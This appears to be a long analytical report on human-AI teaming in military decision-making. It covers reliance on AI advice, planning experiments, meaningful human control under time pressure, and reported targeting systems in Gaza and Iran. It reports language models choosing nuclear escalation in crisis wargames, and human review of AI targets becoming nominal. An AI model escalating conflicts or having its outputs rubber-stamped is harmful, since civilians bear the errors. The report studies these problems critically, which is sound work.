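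Simulations are useful for finding such problems. Building one makes designers state their assumptions exactly, and running it shows what follows from them and can show which quantities an experiment should measure. This simulation cannot show that real planners lose trust at the modelled rate, because Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers. They also wrote expected military practice, such as withdrawing authority under uncertainty, into the equations. When the model reproduces that practice, it mainly shows that the program follows its rules, though they count the result in the model's favour.

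Some of the model's rules are also doubtful. The military advantage of the attack depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so it falls when the planner stops trusting the software, even though disabling the air defences would be just as useful whoever had planned it. The printed formula for workload subtracts the share of work still done by hand, so more manual work would reduce the workload, which contradicts the accompanying description. The 44 percent should not be read as an estimate of anything outside the model.

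### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objections the National Academies committee discusses, thinks designers should stop calling machines teammates. He doubts that designers can build the perfect teammate the word suggests, and thinks users may be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

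This side's best argument is about responsibility. If the ship sinks a trawler, a court can try the officer but not the program. The program also doesn't risk drowning, and it won't feel remorse about the fishermen. Teammates normally expect each other to share the danger and answer for mistakes, so an officer who thinks of the program as a teammate may expect a kind of care that it cannot give. NATO C2COE wants fluid roles and changes of authority, which makes the problem more pressing because a commander who hands a task to software still has to answer for the result.

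The committee accepts that people are legally and morally responsible and should be in charge. It denies that calling a person and an AI a team makes them equal in authority or responsibility. Armed forces have long worked with dogs and birds, and nobody expects a search dog to look for survivors the way a human would. The committee thinks that calling them a team helps designers notice requirements they would otherwise miss, such as mutual support and adapting to changing demands. It conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of these requirements. Language models have since made conversation much easier, but conversation meets only some of the requirements.

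The handover pattern supports the committee's point about design. A specification for a tool would probably require the program to display its message clearly, but would be less likely to require it to confirm that the officer had heard, and to keep tracking the boat until then.

Van den Bosch and colleagues go further, arguing that co-learning requires people to see the AI as a real partner with a human-like mental model and a sense of self, since they may otherwise reject it. This is much harder to defend than the committee's position, because encouraging an officer to believe in a sense of self that the program may not have risks the misplaced trust that Shneiderman fears. In the 2022 experiment, people who had taught the robot were already more likely to say that it had improved, although their teaching had no effect on it.

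The two sides agree on more than their argument over the word "teammate" suggests, because a navy can demand observability or confirmed handovers from something it calls a tool. They disagree about how the word affects the people who hear it, which an experiment could settle. Researchers would give two groups of crews the same program, call it a teammate to one group and a tool to the other, and count how often each group followed the program's wrong advice and rejected its right advice. Until someone runs this experiment, a navy could put the teamwork requirements in its contracts with developers and avoid the word "teammate" with its crews.

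## Whether people and AI together decide better than either alone

A navy buys decision-support software to get better decisions, and there are two standards for judging whether it does. The easier standard is that the officer decides better with the system than without it. The harder one, complementary performance, is that the officer and the AI together decide better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first human augmentation and the second human-AI synergy.

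In the example of the 100 contacts, the officer alone judged 60 correctly, the system alone 80, and the two together 72. Together they met only the easier standard, which was to do better than the officer alone. A navy that tested its officers only with and without the software would report twelve more correct judgements, but would not find out that the system did better on its own.

### When the pair can beat the system

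The officer and the system were both right in 50 cases, only the system in 30, and only the officer in 10. The pair therefore scores 50, plus 30 times the rate at which the officer accepts right advice, plus 10 times the rate at which the officer resists wrong advice. The system alone scores 80, so the pair does better only if the last two terms add up to more than 30. Reliance rates of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough, because they give 50 + 27 + 5 = 82.

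Counting overrides gives the same answer more simply. Each time the officer keeps an answer that the system disagrees with, the pair gets one more case right than the system alone if the officer is right, and one fewer if the system is right. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the officer overrides the system eight times and is right five times, so the pair gets two more cases right overall. In the original example, the officer overrode it 16 times and was right four times, so the pair got eight fewer right. A navy could count right and wrong overrides from its exercise logs.

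The officer can correctly override the system only if the two make different errors. If the system had also been right in all 60 cases the officer got right, no override could have helped, and the pair could not have got more than 80 cases right. The officer must also have some idea of which of them is wrong when they disagree. The system is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so an officer who overrides it at random will be wrong three times out of four on average.

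*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) traces the problem to the information behind each judgement. It defines overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When a weak AI is introduced, the person's expected error changes in proportion to 2 × overlap − 1. An overlap of 0.3 gives −0.4, so the error falls. An overlap of 0.8 gives +0.6, so the error rises, because the person counts information they already had as new evidence. A weak program that rates the boats from the radar picture the officer already has could therefore do harm, while one that uses the helicopter's camera would probably help, even if it were no more capable.

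### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well the person, the AI and the pair each performed. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, the pair did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

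The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options (−0.27). The figure for creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, was positive (0.19), but with only 34 results it could have been chance. Rating the boats is a decision, while drafting a course of action is closer to creation, so a navy might reasonably hope for more from combining people and AI in drafting.

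Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The pair outperformed both when the person was better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

People's tendency to keep their first answer, as they did in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, may be a simpler explanation. When the AI is stronger, a person has to accept its advice nearly every time just to match it, so this habit alone would produce losses. When the person is stronger, ignoring the AI would only match what the person achieves alone, so the gains there must involve some skill in telling good advice from bad.

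In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The analysis therefore provides strong evidence about AI as an adviser but very weak evidence about the teamwork that van den Bosch and Bronkhorst proposed.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pair again beat the person alone (0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (−0.35). This loss is larger than the 2024 figure, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces it to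 −0.20.

Pairs did better, by both standards, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, which the earlier analysis had not found. Both results need testing in further experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The automated method also needs more checking. A second AI agent found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers, but the human checks were small and done by the researchers themselves. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models were probably out of date by the time it appeared.

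### Doctors, lie detection and forecasts

Medicine has some of the clearest tests with capable models, because answers can be checked against a known diagnosis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors scored about the same with GPT-4 as without it, while GPT-4 alone did far better than either group.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a more cooperative design. The clinician and the program each made a diagnosis independently, then the program wrote a synthesis that listed their agreements and disagreements and commented on each. Clinicians who worked this way clearly beat those who used ordinary reference material, whether they saw the program's diagnosis before or after giving their own. They did not beat the program, and the difference was not statistically significant, though a trial of this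 size could easily miss a real gap of five points.

The table also includes two tasks from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4, median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
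| Diagnosis with a written synthesis | 75% | 90% | 82% or 85% |

Only the bird task shows complementary performance, and it is the only one in which the person was stronger than the AI to begin with. Clinicians in the written-synthesis trial came much closer to their program's score than the doctors with GPT-4 did, as a defender of dialogue would expect. However, the two trials used different cases and different programs.

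People may do worse than the AI helping them even when they know how accurate it is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with help from a model that was right about 90 percent of the time. They could see its accuracy and confidence, but were right only 76 percent of the time themselves. As the title suggests, they wrongly rejected confident accusations. "Probably hostile" is also an accusation, but an officer has more reason to hesitate, because accepting a false one may kill fishermen.

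Forecasting is closer to what commanders do. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models predicted how well new business ventures would do before anyone knew the results. Combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's was no more accurate than using the model's alone. But the researchers merged the forecasts only after they were made, so the human could not give the model information it lacked.

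### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most quoted military figures come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025. In the second, DASH-2, software wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff officers took about 16 minutes to write three, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The claim that the software was 400 times faster comes from comparing those rates, 1.25 plans a second against one every 320 seconds. But Major General Robert Claude, who gave the figures, added that not all of the software's plans would work. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* rates the software's accuracy as level with people's, and describes one case where a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent.

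For DASH-3, six companies and one Air Force team brought tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British operators tried them. The machines produced plans up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

The Air Force produced these figures about its own programme. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published them as initial results and quotes Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment. The article doesn't identify the graders, their criteria or the number of plans, or indicate whether the graders knew which plans a machine had written. It also compares the best of several systems with typical human performance, which favours the machines. The speeds are approximate too. A 90 percent reduction from 19 minutes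 leaves about two minutes, but Ohlund also said the systems needed less than one.

A bigger problem for studying cooperation is that these figures compare machines with people and don't measure how the two perform together. One of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If operators did finish the machines' plans, the figure to publish would be the share of finished plans that passed. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that an earlier test did compare human-only teams with human-machine teams at matching weapons to targets, but the planning figures Claude gave again compared the algorithm with the operators.

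People might still help with plans in a way they could not with ratings. Suppose an operator reviews 100 machine plans and throws out half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. If 70 were good, 63 good and 15 bad plans remain, and the share of good ones rises from 70 to 81 percent. Losing the other good plans hardly matters because the commander needs only one, whereas every boat near the ship needs a rating. If 97 were good, the same review raises the share only to about 98 percent. The operator's time would then be better spent choosing among the viable plans, a choice the DASH-3 figures do not address.

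### Where experts and language models choose differently

Nobody can mark a choice in a wargame right or wrong, but researchers can see where people and models choose differently. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and put them in 48 teams. In the scenario, which resembles the patrol-ship case on a larger scale, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, teams set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they choose a response after the weapon misfires and kills Chinese crew members.

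The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the new weapon more, though only to help with targeting.

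The models also reached their choices differently from the experts. The experts argued with each other, while the simulated players mostly agreed, in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results. GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. These models are now old, and the researchers had asked them to imitate human players, so the results are more direct evidence of poor imitation than of poor advice.

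*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four crisis simulations that American students had already played in groups. Players chose economic, security and political actions from menus of three to six options. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16 to 33 percent, about what choosing at random would give.

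Low agreement doesn't necessarily count against the models. They were compared with students, not officers, and two groups of students in the same role might also disagree. The models' justifications are more informative than the level of agreement. They focused on stability and coordination and included little reasoning about an adversary. A staff that wanted a model to argue the enemy's side would have to ask for that explicitly.

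In other games, the models appear much less peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. No model ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, according to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of those with one, becoming much more aggressive as time ran out. The games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more restrained.

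The setup of a game may explain much of this. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a similar crisis in which AI players found peaceful ways out until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear strikes followed. The writers played only a few games and say they cannot tell whether the models or the rules caused the escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions.

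A person and a model can decide better together only if they differ, and these studies leave little doubt that they do. The officer also has to know which of them is wrong, which is hard to learn when the model's advice is inconsistent. An officer could learn to correct for a program that always undervalued diplomacy, but not for one whose advice changes with the phrasing of the question. Staffs could at least run the same question many times and treat a split result as a warning to rely on their own analysis.

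### When the system is much better than the officer

Suppose a new version of the ship's system judges 95 of 100 contacts correctly, while the officer still manages 60. Both are right in 58 cases, only the system in 37, and only the officer in 2. With the same reliance rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the officer who raised the old system's score from 80 to 82 now lowers the new one's from 95 to about 92. The officer's judgement is no worse, but the new system makes far fewer errors for the officer to catch and gives slightly more good advice for the officer to reject by mistake.

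Under these conditions, it no longer makes sense for the officer to recheck every rating against the same evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, makes a related objection to human review of general-purpose AI. With a narrow tool, the reviewer only decides whether a score makes sense in a wider context. When the AI does the whole analysis, the reviewer has to repeat the work to check it properly and loses the promised time savings. The objection goes too far for plans with parts anyone can check quickly, such as whether a bridge will bear a tank, but it is more convincing for an assessment of enemy intentions that draws on hundreds of reports.

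Uncertainty is another common reason for relying on people. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare predicting an enemy's move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors, and conclude that humans must still exercise judgement. But if nobody can reduce the uncertainty, it limits officers as well as AI. The comparison is a good reason to keep several options open, whether a person or an AI is deciding.

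Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022), mostly from the US Army's research laboratory, argue in *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* that people excel in complex, changing situations with incomplete or deceptive information. They offer no experiment comparing people with AI. Programs had already beaten leading professionals at poker, which involves hidden cards and bluffing. Unlike war, though, poker has fixed rules and allows endless practice, so people may keep an advantage in war, but someone would have to measure it.

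However accurate the system is on average, it is still worth involving the officer, who may know facts that the system lacks. When the officer knows such a fact, such as the skiffs' lack of radios, it is best to enter it and let the system recalculate, because an officer who simply overrules the rating might overcorrect. A more accurate system therefore weakens the accuracy argument for a human veto, but not the argument for two-way exchange between the officer and the system.

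Changed conditions are a further reason, because the 95 percent figure applies only to waters and opponents like those in the tests. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An officer who hears that the enemy has started hiding attack craft among trawlers knows the old figure no longer holds, perhaps weeks before the developers can measure a new one. People do not always notice such changes, so a navy would also need regular tests.

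Accuracy cannot settle questions of value either, such as how much risk the ship should take to protect the tanker. The legal and moral reasons for keeping a person in control do not depend on the officer judging contacts better than the AI does.

A navy could let officers enter facts and set priorities freely, but ask them to name a missing fact or a changed condition before they override a rating. After each exercise, it could check how many overrides were right. If fewer than half were, the rule would be too loose.

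## Time pressure and human control in operations

Every form of dialogue takes time. An officer who has to name a missing fact before overriding a rating, for example, needs time to think of one. The kind of deliberation that Ma and colleagues tested would take up nearly all of the patrol ship's four minutes. Armed forces buy decision-support software largely because it is fast, and discussion gives up part of that speed. Without any discussion, though, officers may end up approving ratings they have not examined.

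### Days, minutes and seconds

The conflict is mildest in planning, where a staff has hours or days. Suppose a staff has 12 hours to prepare an attack and normally spends eight of them drafting courses of action. If software drafts them in a few minutes, the staff has time for full collaboration and can use most of the eight hours to wargame the plans, question their assumptions and ask for alternatives. The commander might prefer to attack sooner, before the enemy has finished digging in, and so still has to choose between an early plan and a well-examined one.

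When the boats approach, the officer has only minutes, enough to ask one or two questions, such as what would change the rating, and to enter a fact. Any longer exchange has to happen beforehand. The officer can sometimes gain time by moving the ship. If the boats are one nautical mile from a stationary ship and approaching at 12 knots, the officer has five minutes. If the ship steams away at 10 knots, the boats gain on it at only 2 knots and need 30 minutes (ignoring the time the ship takes to get moving). Against attack craft at 35 knots, the same manoeuvre increases the time only from 103 seconds to 144. A program that suggested turning away could therefore give the officer more time to think than one that explained its rating faster.

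When there are only seconds to respond, there is no time for dialogue between a human and an AI. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and appears 21 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile system that can fire autonomously. Crews use this mode only against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. Humans exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch the mode on.

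Speed is only one reason live supervision may fail. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, also cite jammed communications, too many systems for the available supervisors, and more information than a person can process. In such cases, people may only be able to control the system beforehand, by limiting where, when and how it acts.

### Six conditions for control

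The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons, and states still disagree about what it means. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, worked with the ICRC on what type and degree of control people need in practice to meet legal, ethical and operational requirements. Boardman and Butcher, in work for a NATO exploratory team, identified six dimensions of control, each of which is a matter of degree. The table applies them to the patrol ship.

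| Condition | The officer has more of it when | The officer has less of it when |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Holding fire, hailing the boats and turning away are all allowed, whatever the rating | A standing order requires the crew to fire on anything rated above 90 percent |
| Ability to affect the system | A correction changes the rating, and the crew can restrict what the system does | The screen accepts no input |
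| Time | The rating appears four minutes before the boats arrive | The rating appears 20 seconds before they arrive |
| Understanding of the situation | The officer can see the boats and knows the fishing fleet's habits | A filter has removed some of the boats from the screen |
| Understanding of the system | The officer knows that speed and silence produced the rating, and that one camera is down | The officer sees only a percentage |
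| Ability to predict the system | Exercises have shown the officer how ratings change in rain | An update changed the ratings overnight |

Time spent meeting one of these conditions is unavailable for the others. Suppose the leading boat is four minutes away at 35 knots, and the officer must decide before it comes within a kilometre. That leaves about three minutes. Studying the camera picture takes 40 seconds, hailing the boat and waiting for a reaction takes 60, and questioning the system takes another 60. About 20 seconds remain to decide and give the order. A second minute of questions would improve the officer's understanding of the system but leave no time to hail the boat, which might have revealed who was in it.

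According to Boardman and McNeish, the NATO research group that followed the exploratory team drafted system requirements from the six conditions. One would require the system to provide "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project would define "sufficient" for itself. One navy might specify that a trained officer must be able to find the evidence behind a rating and correct the rating within a minute in 19 of 20 exercises. Another might allow ten seconds and still claim to meet the requirement. Boardman and McNeish expect acceptance tests to involve real users in live or simulated conditions, which would at least reveal a time limit that nobody can meet.

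An officer can meet all six conditions and still accept the rating after three seconds. The conditions describe what a person can do, but the experiments on automation bias show that people do not always do it. Tests of control should therefore include planting wrong ratings in exercises and counting how many the officers catch.

When people lack the time, understanding or means to influence a system, their control over it is only nominal. Boardman and McNeish describe the risk that organisations include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to serve as a "moral crumple zone". Madeleine Elish's term compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An officer who had only 20 seconds and a percentage to go on would take the blame for a sunk trawler without having had a fair chance to save it.

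Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's account of human control puts less weight on intervention. *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2021) sets out their two conditions. The tracking condition requires the person and the AI together to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. A missile defence that fires by itself could meet both conditions if its designers and crew understand it and it holds fire whenever an airliner is near. The patrol ship's system could fail the tracking condition, even with an officer in the loop, if no information about fishermen reached the rating or the officer.

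### Control before the moment of decision

Many people besides the person at the screen have some control over an attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. Prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, allows time to think but relies on less information than real-time control, which is exercised as the problem arises and may leave too little time. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping a way to adjust them at the last minute.

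On the patrol ship, the captain could rule at dawn that nobody readies the guns based on the system's rating alone, and that two people must first see the boats on camera. At that point, the captain has time to discuss the rule with a legal adviser. In fog, however, the rule could stop the crew from defending the ship, so the watch officer needs authority to lift it. As soon as the fog comes in, the system can warn that the rule may soon be impossible to follow, which gives the officer an hour instead of a minute to consider what to do.

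Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people have meaningful control when they make all the moral decisions, although machines may carry out decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo carries out a decision made at launch, while an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is much closer to making one. A naval mine set to explode when it detects the sound of a particular ship falls between the two. The researchers admit that the boundary is unclear and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

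They also rule out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read strictly, this would forbid the patrol ship's system, since its assessment of "probably hostile" influences whether the officer fires. They can't mean it that strictly, because elsewhere they accept decision support as joint work between person and machine. A more workable test would be whether the officer had a real chance to reach the opposite decision, which the six conditions are meant to establish.

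In one of their team design patterns, the machine recognises when a situation raises a moral question and leaves the decision to a person. For example, it might hand over the decision about a group of boats because it has detected children aboard one. The handover has to come early enough for the person to understand the situation. Their example of a late handover is a self-driving car that suddenly returns control in difficult traffic, when the driver has no time to understand what is happening.

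In a study by Van Diggelen and colleagues, eight soldiers worked with dog-shaped robots while walking on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission. Several thought that control mattered but should not add to their workload by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. These wishes conflict, since a robot that reports more takes up more attention. The researchers therefore added a requirement to limit communication and suggested more prior control as one way to meet it. Eight people's comments on an early design are limited evidence for this requirement, but officers on a busy ship's bridge would probably make the same complaints.

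Spreading control also spreads responsibility, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. If the ship sank a trawler, everyone involved could blame the others, because the developer chose the training data, an analyst supplied information on the fleet's habits, the captain set the rule and the watch officer gave the order. One of the deployment tasks Boardman and McNeish list is to record who is responsible for an AI's effects, when people still remember what they agreed to.

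*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes dropping the word "control", which it defines as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. It argues that such control conflicts with autonomy even among people, because commanders delegate to subordinates and expect them to use their own judgement. This objection is fair against constant supervision but much weaker against prior control, which is itself a form of delegation. The comparison with subordinates is also limited, because a captain can hold a lieutenant to account afterwards but cannot do the same with an AI system.

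In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making its members' machines work together but has not settled whose authority they act under. Suppose one ally's frigate tracks the boats and another's fires on them, but the first country requires a camera identification and the second accepts a rating. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. Software could then detect the mismatch in advance, though the governments would still have to decide which threshold applies. Always using the stricter one would be simple, but it could leave a ship waiting for a camera picture that its own government does not require.

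### The NATO report of 2026

On 14 January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a report on meaningful human control in military AI, according to GovConExec (2026). A research group under the organization's Human Factors and Medicine Panel wrote it. The report's emphasis on a system's whole life is familiar, since Boardman and van Diggelen both belonged to the group that drafted the system requirements under the same panel.

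Nordic Defence Sector, summarising NATO's press release, reports that the group found broad agreement that human control is necessary but differing views on what it involves. The report treats control as something that people, machines and organisations must maintain together throughout a system's life. It identifies 17 possible methods, ranging from design guidelines and measures of situation awareness to training for organisations. A "bowtie model" relates these methods across the individual, the system, the organisation and society. The group found no universal solution and recommends involving stakeholders from the start of development.

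The group hopes that its methods will form a basis for further research, but armed forces are already buying software in this area. A navy can use the list of 17 methods to check whether it has forgotten training or incident reporting. It would still need its own trials to learn which methods help an officer who has three minutes to decide.

Human factors specialists worry about the pace of technological change. NATO STO's summary of the symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper warns that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)", because technology changes much faster than people and institutions do.

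### What is known from Gaza and Iran

cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank paper, asserts that AI systems such as language models are now part of active military workflows in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Whether armies use such software is easier to establish than how carefully anyone checks its output.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. The officers said that at one stage of the war, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and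 said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

Both sides agree that the system exists and that people were supposed to review its output, but they disagree about what it did and how thorough the review was. If the officers' account is right, the information reviewers used was as much of a problem as the time they had. About 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be marked by mistake, and checking the target's sex would catch only the cases in which the system had marked a woman, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on the check.

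A commentary in War on the Rocks describes how the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In 2017, Maven was an image-recognition programme. The commentary cites a widely quoted tempo of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, which by its calculation leaves roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision.

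That figure is the length of a day divided by the number of strikes, not a measured review time. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Planners may also have examined many of the targets weeks before the war. But if one senior officer had to approve every strike that day, the average time per strike would have been less than 86 seconds, because the officer also needed to sleep. The commentary's calculation doesn't include the number of reviewers, the time they spent or what they saw, which are needed to determine which of these cases is closest to the truth.

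NATO (2026) announced that its own version of the software had reached full technical operational capability, as confirmed in a letter of 26 June, and had met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations. The platform connects command systems across the Alliance and can run various AI models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. The software is therefore ready, but procedures, staffing and training will also affect whether the officers who use it have enough time and understanding to question its output.

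*Human vs. Machine: Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, deals mostly with drones but describes the same problem. It discusses human approval that remains in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. Adding an approval requirement would not help in that case. The army would have to provide more reviewers, propose fewer targets, or direct the reviewers' attention better.

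### The argument over speed

Advocates of speed argue that an army that decides more slowly than its enemy will lose, and that the enemy is already automating. War on the Rocks partly agrees, treating the ability to match an adversary as a minimum requirement. In Ukraine, according to the Cipher Brief article, one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and frontline units work at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. An army in that position has a strong reason to hurry and few people to spare for checking.

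The benefit of cutting review depends on how long the other steps take and how soon the army must act. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes, of which 40 go to finding the target and getting an aircraft into position, 15 to staff work and 5 to review. Software that reduces the staff work to one minute cuts the total to 46 minutes, and abolishing the review as well cuts it only to 41. In missile defence, however, a five-minute review would make the system useless. People often use the same words to argue for speed in both cases, but the argument is fairly weak for this strike and overwhelming for missile defence.

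Another argument is that refusing useful AI can itself be wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues ask whether it is moral to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot could not meet the requirement for human control in every possible condition. A similar question applies to decision support. If a crew would wrongly fire on 4 of 100 groups of fishermen without the system and only 1 with it, then refusing the system means that three more groups lose their lives or their boats. This is a good argument for a system that has achieved such error rates in realistic tests. It doesn't justify shortening the review, unless the review causes the errors.

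They propose restricting a system to conditions in which its behaviour is morally acceptable, instead of banning it everywhere. For some systems, no such conditions may exist, and the restriction then amounts to a ban. On the patrol ship, the navy might allow the ratings to cue the guns in open water but not among the fishing fleet. The crew would need to know the exact boundary, and an enemy who learned it would have good reason to attack from among the fishing boats.

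A War on the Rocks commentary argues that existing review cannot keep up and that armed forces should redesign it with the help of AI. Software could look up precedents, warn about allies' sensitivities, or act as a red team that tests each proposed target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The commentary acknowledges that software may already have determined which options the commander sees, that questioning it may use up the time it saved, and that people may defer to the reviewing software too.

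Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 50 are wrong. A second program checks them and flags 40 of the wrong ones, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. If a single review team examines only the 135 flagged targets, it has nearly 11 minutes for each instead of 86 seconds, but ten wrong targets go through without human review. If the checker relies on the same data as the first program, it may miss the same errors and flag only 10 of the 50 wrong targets. The other 40 then go through, and the extra check may make everyone more confident in them. An army has to find out whether the two programs make different mistakes before it relies on the checker.

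The last position is that people should keep some judgements, however much this slows decisions. War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy commander in a compound near a cultural site. A strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the secret ceasefire talks he is involved in, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. There is no fixed rule for deciding the second question. Leaving it to a person means accepting that the commander may escape while that person decides.

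Legal questions can require judgement too. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe Taliban fighters firing from the roof of an apartment building that may contain families. The American soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The law requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, but these principles give little guidance when nobody knows who is inside. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the time available. If an army creates the time pressure by generating more targets than its staff can check, it has a weak argument that longer checks were not feasible.

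The moral case for human judgement rests partly on the fact that a program cannot be held accountable. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that machines have no conscious experience of grief, fear or regret, so a program may imitate moral judgement only superficially. But fear does not always improve a decision, as the frightened crew of the *Vincennes* showed. The case is therefore stronger as a claim that people should be responsible for the decision than as a prediction that they will decide better. Someone who believes people should be responsible would have no reason to change their mind if the machine did better in tests.

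These positions can overlap. The War on the Rocks commentary calls for redesigning oversight for machine speed and for allies to agree early on which judgements stay human, with limits that could change as AI improves. A force could use software to identify and sort targets quickly and reserve its officers' time for deciding whether to strike.

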